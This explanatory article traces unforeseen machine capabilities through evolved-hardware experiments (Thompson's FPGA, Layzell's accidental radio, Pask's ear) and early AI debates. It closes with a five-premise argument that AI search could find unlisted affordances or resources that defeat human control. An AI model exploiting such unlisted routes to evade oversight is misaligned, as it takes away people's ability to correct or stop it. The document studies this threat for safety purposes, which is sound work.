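# Capabilities that designers did not foresee, and the risk of losing control of a machine

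## What is a capability that a machine's designers did not foresee?

Around 2000, Paul Layzell, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a computer program to evolve circuits from ten transistors and score each one on how well it oscillated at a set frequency. Some of the high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that these circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, so the program had in effect built a radio.

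An unforeseen capability is something a system can do that its designers neither intended nor predicted. Body parts have also acquired new uses through evolution. A bone that once belonged to the gill apparatus of fish later supported the jaw, and in land animals its descendant carries sound through the middle ear. Unforeseen capabilities are a concern in AI safety because a capable AI system might find a use for its parts or surroundings that nobody had thought of, and people might then be unable to stop or correct it.

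### Inputs, resources and effects

Layzell's circuits gained an input. Bird and Layzell use the term "novel sensor" for a part that comes to respond usefully to a signal the designers never selected. The result does not count if an experimenter lists the signals and a program picks one, because the device itself must determine which of the countless disturbances around it act as stimuli.

A machine can also gain a resource, such as energy, computing power or access to another system. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he measured them with, because it gave them a path to zero volts.

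Designers may also fail to foresee an effect or ability of the machine, rather than something it receives. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of checkers (draughts) programs that learned from experience and came to beat the people who had written them.

These gains differ considerably in their implications for safety. A circuit that picks up a radio signal gains information, but this has little effect if nothing uses the circuit's output. A program with unplanned access to a second computer can act through that computer. The three kinds of gain overlap in practice, since a new input may make a new effect possible.

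### Unintended, unpredicted, undetected

The word "unforeseen" covers several situations that people easily confuse. An outcome can be unintended but still predictable. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner didn't want the extra bottles, but he could have predicted them if he had thought briefly about the instruction.

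The checkers programs are the reverse case. They played well, as their programmers intended, but the programmers could not have said beforehand which tactics they would use to do it.

A capability may also be present in a machine for a long time before anyone detects it. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that took its instructions from punched cards, to work with numbers. In *Notes by the Translator*, her 1843 annotations to a memoir on the engine, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace observed that its mechanism for operations was separate from the numbers it operated on. She wrote that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical pitches in suitable form. This possibility required no additions to the design, but Lovelace did not know whether Babbage had ever viewed his machine as a general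 embodiment of operations.

The evolved radio was unforeseen in all these senses. Layzell wanted an oscillator and did not expect a receiver. The fitness scores were high, so he could not tell from them that anything was odd. He found out by examining the circuits with an oscilloscope.

### Searches, specifications and abstractions

Layzell's program was a search process, a procedure that tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. In an evolutionary search, the computer generates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a formula called the fitness function, and makes the next generation by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. Training a neural network is also a search, but it usually works by making small adjustments, each chosen to improve the score, to one large set of numbers. In experiments like Layzell's, the score depended only on the circuit's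 behaviour, not on its layout.

A specification is the designers' statement of what a system and its parts are supposed to do. Designers write specifications in terms of design abstractions, simplified descriptions that leave out most of a part's physics. Bird and Layzell's example is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells and wiring an engineer can reconfigure by loading bits. Physically, each cell is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. The manufacturer arranges the transistors so that the cell's output quickly settles at a high or low value, so the engineer can ignore them and treat the cell as a logic gate with two possible outputs.

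Engineers use such abstractions to minimize unforeseen side effects. They divide a system into subsystems with separate jobs and let them interact only through those jobs, which insulates each from the inner workings of the others. Bird and Layzell contrast this with tinkering, a word the biologist François Jacob used for natural evolution. A tinkerer often has no plan, uses whatever is available and puts old parts to new uses. An evolutionary search on real hardware resembles tinkering. If the experimenter drops the usual engineering constraints, a candidate can score well because of properties that the abstraction leaves out, and nothing in the procedure will flag this as improper.

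An affordance is a resource or opportunity in a system's surroundings that the system can use to affect the world. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For an AI assistant, an email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages without a person's approval is a permission. The distinction is useful here because a system can have an affordance that nobody has thought to grant or refuse it permission to use.

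Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues found that published definitions roughly agree on this but differ on how capable the system must be and whether people could ever regain control.

### Can a machine surprise its maker?

Lovelace also wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. She said it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate analytical truths. Later writers quote her against the idea that a machine can have capabilities its designers did not foresee. She was warning against exaggerated hopes for a machine that did not yet exist, because she had noticed that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then, in reaction, undervalue it.

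Lovelace claimed only that the engine's method had to come from the person who gave the orders. She accepted that it could produce results no one knew in advance. She insisted that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. She expected it to reach results that human calculators could not reach in practice, and gave the Moon's motion as an example. Of about 295 coefficients that astronomers had computed for perturbations in that motion, fourteen differed in sign from one calculation to another, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She even suggested that people might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily and set the engine to work on them, to get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.

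Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) considers a version of what he called Lady Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He acknowledged that a critic could attribute the surprise to Turing's mind and give the machine no credit. That complaint does not affect his more general point that someone who knows a fact does not automatically know everything that follows from it. A programmer can therefore know every instruction in a program and still not know what it will do.

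Turing's reply accounts for surprise, but it doesn't explain how a machine could be better at something than its maker. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), argued that it could in a 1952 paper, listed at ashby.info as *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* A designer who had to supply every good move himself could pass on no more skill than he had. But producing possible moves takes so little skill that a random source can do it, and the hard part is selecting among them. If the designer builds a device that selects moves by their results, it can keep moves he would never have found. He has to supply a test for success, but he doesn't need to know which moves will pass it.

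By the end of the decade there was a working example. Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the checkers programs developed at IBM in a lecture of December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. The simplest kind of game-playing program, on his account, gives numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces won or lost and their mobility, and chooses the move with the greatest total. In the linear case the value of a position is

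V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures one feature and each w is its weight. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games, and works out which weights would have matched the won games best. Then it plays on with those. The programmer chooses the features, and the weights come out of the record of play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, the programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, although they remained clumsy in the end game. He conceded that their repertory of features was rigid. He still credited them with originality, both in their tactics and in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

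Wiener disputed the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and rejected the inference that a machine must therefore always remain open to human interference. He granted that people may in principle eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but they may do so too late if it works much faster than they can think. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but no longer send signals about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch is in difficulty if he does not know when to use it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot efficiently interrupt a machine, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want.

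Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either that magic is real or that the human will is an illusion.

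Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and approved of his 1952 view that the danger in machines lay in human stupidity, not in any independent will. According to Samuel, Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Samuel reported that computers had since outgrown many of those limits, but he still agreed with Wiener's 1952 view.

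Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the checkers program did, but disagreed about what had been "put in" to it. If the phrase means that a program's behaviour follows from its instructions and data, Samuel was right about his own program, since every weight came from a rule he had written and a record of games. But if it means that the programmer knew what he was putting in, Wiener had the better case. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions allow for this, because a rule can have consequences that the programmer who wrote it never worked out. Wiener's worry about timing holds on either reading, because tracing a bad outcome back to an instruction does not help the programmer interrupt it.

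The evolved radio doesn't fit either man's account very well. None of its transistors malfunctioned, and the signal that earned the high score came from the room, not from a rule that Layzell had written. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced such a sensor, because the writer of a simulation must specify in advance how each stimulus affects each part. For new senses, then, Samuel's maxim holds up better in a simulation than in a physical circuit.

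### The argument from unforeseen capabilities to loss of control

The modern argument combines Ashby's point about selection with Wiener's point about control, and applies both to AI. It has five premises.

1. Parts have more properties than their specification names. A transistor in a logic cell also has a temperature, a capacitance and a response to nearby electric fields.
2. A search that scores only results will use any property that helps. It has no means of telling a permitted way of scoring well from one that the designers would have ruled out.
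3. Designers cannot list all such uses in advance. The claim covers combinations of parts, and combinations of parts with their surroundings, as well as the parts taken singly.
4. Developers make AI systems by searches of this kind, and the finished systems can search for themselves. An AI agent that tries one approach to a task after another and keeps what works is running a search of its own, after training has ended.
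5. Some of the unlisted uses would give a system resources or effects that defeat human control. The premise requires only that such uses exist and that a search could reach them. It does not require the system to want anything.

If all five hold, people could lose control of an AI system in a way that nobody had listed, so nobody would have taken specific precautions against it.

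## How did an evolved chip come to work in a way its maker could not explain?

The first two premises of the argument are that parts have unlisted properties and that a search will use any of them that help. Adrian Thompson, a colleague of Layzell's at the University of Sussex, ran the best-known experiment that supports both. His paper for a 1996 conference, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit that he evolved on an FPGA by testing every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulation. Researchers call this method intrinsic hardware evolution. The finished circuit did its job without visible error, but Thompson could not explain how it worked.

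### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, which are voltages that jump between a high and a low level. One repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). Thompson wanted the output to go to 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

To tell the two tones apart, an engineer would normally use a clock, a regular pulse that keeps the parts of a chip in step. The circuit could then count the ticks between peaks of the incoming wave and would find ten times as many for the slower tone (Davidson, 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*, *New Scientist*). Thompson supplied no clock. He also left out external resistors and capacitors, which can time a signal by how quickly the capacitors charge. That left only the logic cells, which each pass on a signal in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The two waves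 take a full millisecond and a tenth of a millisecond to repeat, so the circuit had to judge intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than the reaction time of its parts. Thompson said many people thought this would be impossible.

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 4,096 cells in a square grid. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, which it takes from its four neighbours, and it can also pass a neighbour's signal through unchanged. All the internal connections run one way, so no arrangement of the cells can damage the chip. Thompson could therefore load any string of bits without first checking that it made sense as a circuit.

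### How the search worked

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, or 18 for each of the 100 cells. Thompson called the string a genotype, by analogy with an organism's genes. The bits set what each cell computed and what it sent to each neighbour. A genetic algorithm, the kind of evolutionary search he used, began with 50 random strings and repeated these steps in every generation:

1. Load each string onto the chip, play the test tones and score the output.
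2. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
3. Choose parents for the other 49 strings by rank, so that the top string can expect twice as many offspring as the middle one.
4. With probability 0.7, cut two parents at the same point and join the first part of one to the second part of the other (crossover).
5. Flip bits at random, on average 2.7 of the 1,800 in each new string (mutation).

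The mutation rate needs some care. With no mutation the search can only reshuffle the bits it already has, and with too much it loses good strings faster than selection can preserve them. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, took a formula for the limit from Eigen and Schuster's work on the evolution of molecules:

m = ln(σ) / l,

where m is the chance that any one bit changes, l is the length of the string, and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the rest of the population. Multiplying m by l gives the number of changes per string, which is just ln(σ). If σ is 2, the limit is about 0.7 changes per string, however long the string is. The formula assumes an infinite population without crossover. Thompson and colleagues recommended somewhat higher rates in practice, partly because many bits may have no effect on the circuit,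 and changes to those bits do no harm. Thompson arrived at 2.7 from this theory and a little trial and error.

Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations of 50 strings each, or about 250,000 evaluations. At five seconds per evaluation, that would take about two weeks. He reports that it actually took two to three weeks, during which he was busy with another project.

There are 2^1800 possible strings, or about 7 × 10^541, and the search tested less than one in 10^536 of them. It could succeed because nearly all the candidates were small variations on strings that had already scored well. Many different strings must also have been good enough, since the search would have had almost no chance of finding a single winning string among so many.

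### What earned a high score

To score a circuit, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, recorded the total output during each burst. Thompson then calculated

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz bursts) |,

where iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst t. The formula rewards a large difference between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so it did not matter which tone produced the high voltage.

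The constants k₁ and k₂ (1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973) are nearly equal, but the small difference between them was essential. A square wave of either frequency is high half the time and should give the same total, but the integrator responded slightly differently to the two. Thompson therefore chose the constants by measurement so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. When both constants were 1, such circuits received a small score because of this discrepancy, and the search never progressed beyond them.

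An earlier version of the score had failed for another reason. It recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, so slight progress earned no credit. The integrator rewarded slight progress and also intermediate voltages, which a digital designer would have tried to eliminate.

### From a constant voltage to a clean answer

Thompson photographed the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope as the search went on. In the first generation, the winner produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and it won only because of measurement noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. The high parts of the output wave also carried a faint ripple faster than the chip's maximum rate for logical transitions, so the cells were already doing something other than digital logic.

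By generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the input for the 10 kHz tone. The search refined this behaviour until about generation 1,100, after which the behaviour disappeared. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone, with strange, irregular waveforms for both. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

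The cells act as logic gates only if their transistors have time to settle at a high or low value. The fitness function did not require them to settle, so the search could connect the cells in loops where they did not settle and behaved as analogue amplifiers.

By generation 2,800 the outputs had swapped, so that the output was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only remaining defect was rapid flickering on the 10 kHz tone. The output looked perfect at generation 3,500, but infrequent spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Thompson saw no further change after that. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no perceptible delay when the tone changed. According to Davidson, it was then fairly easy to continue the process until the circuit could tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart.

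### Cells that mattered without a wire to the output

Thompson first looked for cells that could not affect the result. He traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output, and about half of the circuit was not on any of them.

He then tested which cells affected the chip's performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at 0 or 1) and measured the fitness again, for longer than during evolution. If performance was unchanged, the program left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Some cells in the top-left corner had effects too slight for the program to detect one at a time, but the damage was noticeable once it had clamped them all. Thompson checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp. This left 32 cells that affected performance.

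A few of those 32 had no path to the output. Clamping one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbour took that cell's own output as an input. Thompson concluded that these cells must be influencing their neighbours by some means other than the signal wiring. He suggested that they might interact through their shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one conductor disturbs another nearby. He did not establish whether either was the cause.

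Popular accounts have made the chip seem stranger than it was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that the chip used 37 cells, five of them unconnected, and that it could no longer tell the tones apart if Thompson disabled any one of the five. Davidson also gives 32 cells plus another five. Thompson's own total is 32, and his diagram of the working part includes the unconnected cells. Only one of the unconnected cells was close to indispensable. Damn Interesting also names magnetic fields as the most likely mechanism, but Thompson did not rank the mechanisms he suggested.

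It was even less clear how the circuit measured time at all. Thompson told Davidson that the feedback loops probably produced delayed copies of the signal that interfered with the original, but added, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." Layzell (1998) explains in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that this was hard to find out because test equipment could not reach the individual elements inside an FPGA, and no practical simulation could reproduce all the physical properties that the circuit might be using.

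Further measurements at Sussex explained part of how the chip worked. The input stays high for half a millisecond during each cycle of the slow tone, but the loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of its rising, and no detectable activity remains. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long it had been high. Something in the chip therefore keeps a trace of how long the pulse lasted, perhaps through a slow change of charge on a capacitance that no designer put there. The loops begin to oscillate differently after a long pulse than after a short one, and the rest of the circuit turns that difference into a steady voltage. The unconnected cells lie beside or along the route of these signals, and interfering with them probably alters sensitive delays. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones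 apart, and the physical basis of the timing remained unidentified.

### Temperature, location and other chips

The circuit tolerated a fairly wide range of frequencies. At its usual temperature of about 31°C, it gave a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, because the circuit had no clock and its only time reference was the physics of its parts, which varies with temperature. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, it no longer handled its two test tones perfectly, and the output pulsed briefly to the wrong voltage. It did work perfectly across the 10-degree range to which the population had been exposed during evolution, and Thompson thought no one could reasonably expect more.

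In his paper, Thompson moved the final population to a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, and the fittest circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member came within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back, its best circuit also got worse, but another member worked perfectly. Many retellings say that the circuit failed on another chip. Thompson raised this possibility in the paper, since nominally identical chips differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, but he did not report testing it there.

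The Sussex researchers later tried a different chip of the same model and found that performance was worse. Damn Interesting is therefore fair to say that the program "did not work reliably" on other chips, but "failed" is too strong. The evidence supports the claim that the circuit depended on one particular piece of silicon, and also suggests that a population of similar circuits can adapt to another piece quite quickly.

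### Why engineers do not design circuits like this

Thompson argued that designing the circuit on paper would require solving equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, at every stage of the work. Nobody can do that, so engineers restrict what they build. They divide a system into parts simple enough to understand and limit how those parts interact. They then treat each finished group of parts as a single part of a larger system and repeat the process at the next level.

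A clock is one such limit. It makes each part wait until its neighbours have settled, so an engineer can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson's circuit broke this rule, and its unconnected cells broke another, that parts should interact only through their wires. These restrictions also exclude circuits that would work. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum hypothesised in *Explorations in design space* (1999) that conventional methods never consider most of the possible electronic circuits. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a "genius designer" might prove him wrong.

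Some evolved circuits can be explained. Layzell describes an earlier one that Thompson evolved in a simulation of the same kind of chip. It had to oscillate slowly, again using only gates that were far too fast. Analysis showed that it ran two rapid oscillations at nearly the same frequency, and that the slow one was the beat between them, the same effect heard when two piano strings are slightly out of tune. The method was unusual, but Thompson could find it because everything that happened in the simulated circuit followed from properties listed in the simulation, which was not guaranteed for a circuit evolved on the real chip.

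Thompson had removed the usual design restrictions on purpose. He told Davidson that he was curious whether evolution would do new things with hardware once it was free of them. So he expected the search to exploit the chip's physics, but he did not foresee which physics it would use or how. The circuit's method, which relied on a timing effect, was unforeseen, but the circuit used it only for the task Thompson had set. The experiment is strong evidence for the first two premises, at least where designers lift the usual restrictions, but it has much less bearing on the fifth, about uses that would defeat human control.

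### Attempts to repeat the experiment on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series shortly after Thompson's experiments. The company had published what each configuration bit did, which was unusual, and later manufacturers kept this secret. Experiments of this kind largely stopped until other researchers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used the iCE40 to evolve unclocked circuits again, on 96 blocks of logic.

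Their first task rewarded large swings in the output voltage and confirmed that the method worked. The second, which Thompson had also set, was to oscillate at a chosen frequency. They used his formula, fitness = 1/|f − n|, where f is the desired number of pulses per second and n is the number counted. The search reached the maximum score in about 75 generations. An oscilloscope showed that the winning circuit produced a steady high voltage with irregular dips. Each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse, so the total over one second could be right even though the pulses were unevenly spaced. Over longer periods, the frequency was sometimes wrong by as much as 100 pulses per second.

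Whitley and colleagues then loaded this oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. On the original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and after refrigeration the circuit took several minutes to start working. It recovered at normal temperature in both cases. The popular story about Thompson's circuit therefore fits this one better. Three chips are a small sample, though, and the oscillator was unsteady even on the chip where it evolved. The researchers also loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so ordinary unclocked circuits also vary somewhat between chips.

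They had not yet reproduced the tone discriminator, which takes much longer to evolve. Each upload to the chip took about 3.5 seconds, so uploading 250,000 candidates would have taken ten days. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports success a year later, also on an iCE40, with a method that reconfigured the chip over 130 times faster than earlier approaches. Evolved circuits can therefore tell tones apart on more than one design of chip. The new circuit may work differently from Thompson's, and only a similar cell-by-cell analysis could show whether it too depends on parts with no wire to the output.

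## How did a circuit meant to oscillate become a radio receiver?

Thompson could not explain how his circuit measured time, partly because no probe could reach the inside of the chip. Layzell built a circuit board, the "evolvable motherboard", to avoid this problem. It has about 1,500 electronic switches on a 48-by-48 triangular grid of wires. Smaller boards plug into it and carry the parts for an experiment, such as transistors or amplifiers, and the switches determine how those parts connect. A computer can reset every switch in less than a millisecond. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at about 10^420.

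The switches are semiconductor devices. One that is on behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. In an early experiment, Layzell started the search from a poor NOT gate (a circuit whose output is the opposite of its input). Over 470 generations the score tripled, although the circuit still used the same single transistor in much the same way. Most of the gain came from the switches, which Layzell had installed to connect other parts. The improved circuit used them as resistors. It ran every spare path on its part of the board to 0 volts, which lowered the resistance because resistors side by side have less resistance than one alone.

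### Why Layzell rewarded noise

Engineers usually time an oscillator with a resistor and a capacitor. Lower frequencies need larger resistor and capacitor values, and large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. Layzell therefore wanted to evolve an oscillator that ran at exactly 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second) without capacitors. He plugged ten transistors into the motherboard and used a genetic algorithm similar to Thompson's.

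The task was harder with transistors than with logic gates. A network of transistors oscillates only if the voltages within it are set precisely, whereas a loop of gates will probably oscillate anyway. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (size) of an oscillation, but random circuits hardly ever oscillated, so the search had almost nothing to select. So he decided to reward the amplitude of any output, even noise.

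Bird and Layzell give the fitness function as

fitness = a + k × (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) × (F − |F − f|), if f is above 60 Hz,

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below.

Here a is the average amplitude of the output and f is its average frequency over 20 readings. fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of those readings, and F is the target of 25 kHz. The constant k converts a frequency into a voltage, and Layzell set it so that kF was 3 volts. The last bracket is greatest when f equals F and falls equally on either side. The ratio fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and smaller for one that varies. Layzell chose the 60 Hz limit so that 50 Hz hum from the British mains supply would not count as oscillation.

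The instrument that measured frequency responded only to signals larger than 10 millivolts (mV), so a circuit with a weaker output scored only a. By rewarding amplitude, Layzell gave the search a way to progress from almost no output to noise strong enough for the instrument to measure. After that, the frequency term could dominate. If a is in volts like the frequency term, a steady 25 kHz oscillator with an amplitude of 100 mV scores 3.1. A signal of only 30 mV scores 3.03, about 2% less, if all its readings are 25 kHz. A signal that averages 25 kHz but wanders between 20 and 30 kHz loses much more, because its frequency term falls from 3 to 2.

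Layzell used a converter that turned frequency directly into a voltage before the computer sampled it, which avoided an error called aliasing. An instrument that samples a fast signal too seldom can record a slower one, just as a film can show a fast-spinning wheel turning slowly. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits, evolved on FPGAs, that appeared to hit their target frequencies because of aliasing but actually produced a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target. Layzell's score could still be misleading because he measured each circuit only briefly.

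### An aerial made from the circuit board

After loading each circuit, the equipment waited 5 milliseconds for the readings to settle, then took 20 samples 0.1 milliseconds apart. The measurement covered 2 milliseconds, in which a 25 kHz signal completes only 50 cycles. Any signal that stayed steady for that long would look like the output of a steady oscillator, wherever it came from.

The oscilloscope let Layzell watch the circuits for longer. The radio circuits' output was only 10 to 50 mV, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The signals from nearby PCs had apparently been stable enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. Bird and Layzell did not identify which part of the computers produced the signals.

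To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input with a very high impedance, meaning one that draws hardly any current. A passing radio wave produces only a tiny voltage in a piece of metal, and an input that drew much current would reduce it to almost nothing. The motherboard's printed copper tracks served as the aerial. They led to a programmable switch that was open, or off, which counts as no connection on a circuit diagram. This switch served as the input, with an impedance of at least 100 megohms (100 million ohms).

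The researchers confirmed the high impedance through a side effect. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its steady output voltage rose and stayed high while the hand remained there. The voltage fell if the person was earthed. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate behaved like this, much as an electrometer, an instrument that detects electric charge, would. The response to a hand had presumably played no part in the score, and was a by-product of the high-impedance input that radio reception required.

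The circuits were receivers only in the loose sense that they passed on an oscillation generated by something else. They did not tune in to a station or extract a message. No one at Sussex had chosen the copper tracks as an aerial. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) described the work in the arts journal *Leonardo*, but a late editorial change made the text read "We achieved this" about the aerial and input. The journal later printed a correction crediting the circuits.

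### The runs that produced real oscillators

Layzell's experiment is famous as an accident, but ten of its 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of 25 kHz and amplitudes of at least 100 mV. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their target frequencies. They do not say how many of the other ten runs produced a radio.

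The *New Scientist* report *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) omits this half of the result. It says that several thousand generations led to one "clear winner", which was a radio. It also says that, after exhaustive tests, the researchers traced the aerial to one long track on the board, and that Bird thought a single mutation had probably made reception possible. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) includes the successful oscillators and quotes the researchers on how hard they were to explain.

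The real oscillators were harder to explain than the radios. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. He probed a typical circuit and found that it did not use the beat between two faster oscillations, the mechanism that had explained Thompson's simulated oscillator. The researchers also simulated a circuit with all the stray capacitance they expected it to have, but the simulation did not oscillate. They suspected that the switches were involved but could probe only the switches' connections, not the circuitry inside them. The motherboard made most of the circuit accessible, but not enough of it to explain how it oscillated. An unforeseen mechanism can therefore produce the behaviour a designer wants, and the designer then has less reason to look for it.

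### Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor in a comparable way. Its maker was Gordon Pask (1928–1996), a British inventor who took up cybernetics after reading Wiener as a student at Cambridge. In *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, Bird and Di Paolo describe his earlier machine Musicolour, which projected coloured patterns in response to live music. Electronic filters picked out features such as pitch and rhythm, and the machine varied their settings when the music became repetitive. Musicians could train it to associate certain sounds with certain patterns. But each setting had only eight possible values, all fixed in advance, and a microphone supplied the sound.

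The device Pask demonstrated in 1958 was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with several small platinum electrodes in it, connected to a source that could supply only a limited current. It had no microphone. Iron came out of the solution where the current was strongest, forming a thread between electrodes. The thread conducted better than the liquid around it, so more current flowed along it the next time. If the current stopped, the acidic solution dissolved the thread.

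Threads grew fine branches, most of which dissolved, leaving those on the path of greatest current. Because the total current was limited, neighbouring threads competed for it, though unstable ones sometimes merged into a single structure. Over time, a stable network could form in the dish. Pask connected some electrodes to an output device to judge what the network was doing. When he liked the result, he rewarded the network with more current, which allowed more growth, but he did not specify what form that growth should take.

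Vibration, temperature, chemicals and magnetic fields all affected how the threads grew. Any of them could become an input if its effect on the output was rewarded with more current. According to Bird and Layzell, Pask trained one network in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew networks that could detect magnetism and differences in acidity.

The evidence for the ear is weaker than the evidence for the radio, because Bird and Layzell relied on published accounts of a device that was by then more than 40 years old. A page headed *Roots* (2007), on a blog about Pask and art, includes a note on later attempts by Bird and the artist Andy Webster to grow similar metal structures. Bird used copper sulphate and electrodes about 0.2 millimetres apart. Growth appeared within five minutes, some of it in the wrong place because a protective varnish had dissolved.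 The threads are evidently easy enough to grow, but the note does not report a trained ear, so it does not independently support Pask's claim that they could be trained to respond to sound.

### Three conditions for a novel sensor

Bird and Layzell argue that selection can form a novel sensor only in a device with three properties:

1. The device is situated in the physical world.
2. Its basic parts have no fixed functions.
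3. Those parts are sensitive to a wide range of influences from their surroundings.

Both devices were physical. Pask's also had no fixed functions at first, since its threads did not exist until the current produced them. The radio is a less pure case because its transistors and switches were made in factories and kept their structure throughout. But Layzell did not require them to operate in the usual ways, so a track meant to carry current between parts could serve as an aerial, and an open switch as an input.

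In both cases, the devices were sensitive to a wide range of influences. Pask reported sensors for three kinds of stimulus. The radio circuits responded to radio waves and to a hand, and other circuits on the motherboard depended on nearby laboratory equipment.

A puddle of salty water also meets the three conditions, so they cannot be enough. Something must preserve the useful responses, which is why Bird and Layzell mention selection. Layzell's fitness function did this automatically, and Pask did it by hand. Pask chose tones as the stimulus and rewarded his network for telling them apart, but he did not design the part that detected them. Layzell neither chose the radio signal nor designed a part to detect it. If a novel sensor must respond to a signal that the designer never selected, the radio fits the definition better than Pask's ear.

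### The claim that a simulation cannot do this

Bird and colleagues use a classification by Peter Cariani, a theorist of adaptive systems, to explain what is new about such a sensor. Cariani calls a system's basic elements its primitives. A robot's primitives include the distinctions its sensors can make and the actions its motors can perform. A machine that learns can combine its primitives in new ways, as a writer forms new words from an alphabet. A structurally adaptive machine can also create new primitives, which is like adding letters to the alphabet.

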